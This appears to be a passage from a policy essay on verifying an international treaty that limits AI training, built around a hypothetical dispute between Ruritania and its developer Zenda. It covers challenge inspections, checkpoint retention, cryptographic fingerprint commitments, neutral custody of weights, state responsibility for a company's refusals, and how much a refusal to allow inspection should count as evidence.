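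Even five days is too long to let deletion continue, because software that replaces a checkpoint every hour would overwrite 120 of them. Deletion should stop when the request arrives, and the explanation can come later. The draft also lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before a challenge inspection. But a developer can send a model's weights out over the network, so inspectors would need to monitor that too.

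Political alliances may keep anyone from requesting an inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties, reports that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a governing council whose first members would be the United States and China. If an inspection needed both votes, either could block an inspection of itself.

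Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. This would make a refusal easier to judge, because a state could not so easily dismiss the request as harassment by a rival.

### A sequence of access offers

The treaty could list several kinds of inspection in order of how much they reveal:

1. Inspectors check randomly chosen racks for signs that somebody has tampered with the monitoring equipment, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests.
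2. Zenda accounts for its chips' time.
3. An agreed program tests the model on isolated machines and reports only a pass or a fail.
4. A data centre that both sides trust re-runs randomly chosen stretches of the training.
5. An expert acceptable to both sides reads the disputed parts of the training log.
6. Inspectors copy the weights and read the code and the whole log themselves.

Inspectors should start near the top of the list and ask for more only if the results leave a serious doubt. If they began with the sixth option, they would get many innocent refusals and learn little from them.

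A refusal is most telling when a state refuses the least intrusive inspection that could still reveal the breach. For Zenda, that is the pass-or-fail test. A guilty state could safely accept the rack inspection, because an intact power meter doesn't show what a model can do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a breach is 20% before a state refuses anything. If 95% of guilty states and 60% of innocent ones would refuse the sixth option, a refusal would raise that probability only to 28%. If 80% of guilty states and 4% of innocent ones would refuse the pass-or-fail test, a refusal would raise it from 20% to 83%.

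A state that refuses the pass-or-fail test will almost certainly refuse anything more intrusive. The tribunal should therefore base its calculation on the refusal of the test and not multiply in the later refusals as separate evidence. As the game-theory example showed, safer inspections give innocent states more reason to accept, which makes the remaining refusals more informative.

### Neutral custody and lodged fingerprints

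A neutral custodian, perhaps the inspectorate or a state that both sides trust, could hold copies of the weekly checkpoints. Zenda could no longer destroy the only copy, but it would worry that the custodian might leak or misuse the model. Harack and colleagues mention encrypting a stream of verification data with keys from both the inspected party and the inspectors. The parties could encrypt the stored checkpoints the same way, so that opening a copy would require both keys.

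If Zenda deleted its own files, the tribunal could ask for Zenda's key to the custodian's copy. Withholding the key would be a refusal that Zenda could still reverse, which is easier to judge than a permanent loss. If Zenda destroyed the key, however, the copy would be useless. The parties could split a spare key among several trustees, though a government with military secrets might not agree.

Some developers may not let full checkpoints leave their buildings, even in encrypted form. They could still lodge fingerprints. A lodged fingerprint works as a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without disclosing them. It would expose a later substitution in these steps:

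1. Whenever Zenda's software saves a checkpoint, it calculates a fingerprint from the file and the previous fingerprint. Nobody can then change one entry without changing every later one.
2. The software sends the fingerprint to the custodian within the hour. The custodian records when it arrived and returns a signed receipt.
3. Inspectors later choose at random which checkpoints to examine. Zenda could not have known their choice when it lodged the fingerprints.
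4. Zenda produces the chosen files on a secure machine, which recalculates their fingerprints. If somebody has altered or replaced a file, its fingerprint will not match.
5. Inspectors re-run the training from one checkpoint to the next.

Harack and colleagues propose the same order for checking a deployed model's answers. If the inspected party commits to its records before inspectors choose a sample, it has "limited ability to circumvent verification without being caught". An outsider could guess the contents of a short log entry and check whether the guess produces the same fingerprint. Adding a secret random number to the entry before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

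The fifth step is necessary because a file can have a valid fingerprint and still be a decoy. Zenda could train a harmless model on a few chips, lodge its fingerprints and claim that the whole data centre was used to train it. Re-running the training would show how much computing the decoy needed, and the rest of the data centre's computing time would remain unexplained.

The re-run may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, which avoids such differences. On other systems, inspectors would have to allow for small discrepancies.

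If Zenda claimed that it had never saved a checkpoint in week six, the fingerprints it had lodged would contradict that claim. They could not restore a deleted checkpoint, though, because nobody can rebuild a file from its fingerprint.

A dishonest developer could lodge random numbers and later claim to have lost the files. Inspectors should therefore test some checkpoints during training.

### When the developer refuses

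Zenda might shut out inspectors whom Ruritania wanted to admit. Under the general law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private company's acts do not count as a state's acts merely because the company is based there. They do count if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly.

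Without a special clause, Zenda's refusal would therefore count as Ruritania's act if the defence ministry had ordered it, but not if Zenda had defied the government. Ruritania could still be responsible for its own failure to act, as Albania was for failing to warn ships. The accusers would have to show what Ruritania was obliged to do and what it could have done.

Refusals are much easier to judge when an agreement expressly requires states to secure access. The draft treaty forbids each state to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits, and Article X requires the state itself to open a suspected site. Under such a clause, Ruritania would be in breach if the inspectors could not get in, even if it was Zenda that kept them out. When work is spread across countries, the draft is also meant to hold each state responsible for the part within its jurisdiction.

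Such a duty is fair only if governments have the power to perform it. The treaty should require them to pass laws that let inspectors enter private data centres and let courts enforce the inspectors' requests. The United States passed a similar law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Even when Ruritania is held responsible for Zenda's refusal, the refusal is mainly evidence about the model, because Zenda knows what it trained. If the model turns out to be prohibited, Ruritania has also broken any duty to prevent such training. But the refusal is hardly evidence that Ruritania's government knew about the model. To judge what the government knew, the tribunal should look at the government's own conduct, such as whether it sought a court order or helped Zenda resist one.

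### The Zenda dispute, with a sincere refusal

Suppose Ruritania had joined a treaty with all these provisions. In July, automatic monitoring flags Zenda's eleven weeks of heavy computing, and the inspectorate sends a request. Zenda stops all deletion within two hours.

Two days later, Ruritania objects to handing over the weights because its defence ministry uses the model. It also objects to an inspector who used to work for one of Zenda's rivals, but accepts a replacement. It proposes running the pass-or-fail test on isolated machines inside Zenda's building.

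Zenda reports that it has lost its full checkpoint from week six, because a disk failed before Zenda could send the custodian a copy. It supplies the disk's fault record, the deletion records and the receipt for the fingerprint. Inspectors test the weights saved on the days before and after, as well as the final model, and all pass.

In the invented figures, Ruritania's refusal to hand over everything had raised the probability of a breach to 28%. If the tests detect 80% of prohibited models and never fail a harmless one, passing them lowers that probability to about 7%. Zenda may still owe a small penalty for failing to keep the checkpoint, but the tribunal has no good reason to infer that the file was incriminating.

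### The Zenda dispute, with an evasive refusal

Now suppose Ruritania answers just before every deadline and cites national security without identifying a secret. It rejects three lists of inspectors, then lets a fourth team examine the racks but refuses the pass-or-fail test, even inside Zenda's building.

After five weeks, Zenda produces its weekly checkpoints, but the files from weeks six and seven do not match the lodged fingerprints. Zenda says it converted them to another format, which could be innocent, but it cannot produce the originals or the conversion program. The custodian has encrypted copies of both. Zenda says it has lost its key, and Ruritania had refused to let trustees hold a spare.

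Refusing the test alone raises the probability of a breach to 83%. The mismatched files and the lost key raise it further, but the tribunal can't treat the three as independent, because a single decision to hide the model could explain them all. It should ask how often all three would occur if the state and its developer were innocent.

It could reasonably infer that the checkpoints from weeks six and seven would have shown the prohibited capability, or something close to it. The inference should remain open to correction if Zenda finds the key, and it would not establish that Ruritania's government knew what Zenda was training unless other evidence showed that officials had directed the obstruction.

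### What these provisions would miss

A treaty can require a developer to save checkpoints but not to write down a secret purpose, so inspectors would have to learn about any such purpose from people. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state periodically send relevant employees to a building that inspectors have secured, where each can speak privately. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer cannot identify a whistleblower by how long they talked, though loyal or frightened employees may still say nothing.

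Retention rules and lodged fingerprints also do little about a data centre that nobody has declared. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could evade inspectors by finishing its work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. *If Anyone Builds It* says that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but it expresses uncertainty about those with 1,000. Under its efficiency assumptions, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations in about twelve days.

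Ruritania's refusal to open a particular warehouse can be informative if inspectors have good evidence about that warehouse, but Ruritania could hardly prove that it has no secret data centres anywhere.

Distrust of the inspectors is harder to address. Article X requires both the accused and the accuser to approve the inspection team. This protects the accused but also lets it block every team. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, and a treaty could require each state to approve enough of them before any dispute arises.

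Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Some inspectors may therefore hope to work for a developer later, which gives that developer's rivals a legitimate reason to worry about their own secrets.

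A state may also fear, as Iran does, that inspections will help its enemies attack. The notes to the draft treaty point out that gathering chips in declared facilities makes them easier to strike in a crisis, and cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's enrichment sites. Harack and colleagues suggest hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips without learning exactly where they are. That would help with routine monitoring, but not when inspectors need to enter a suspected site.
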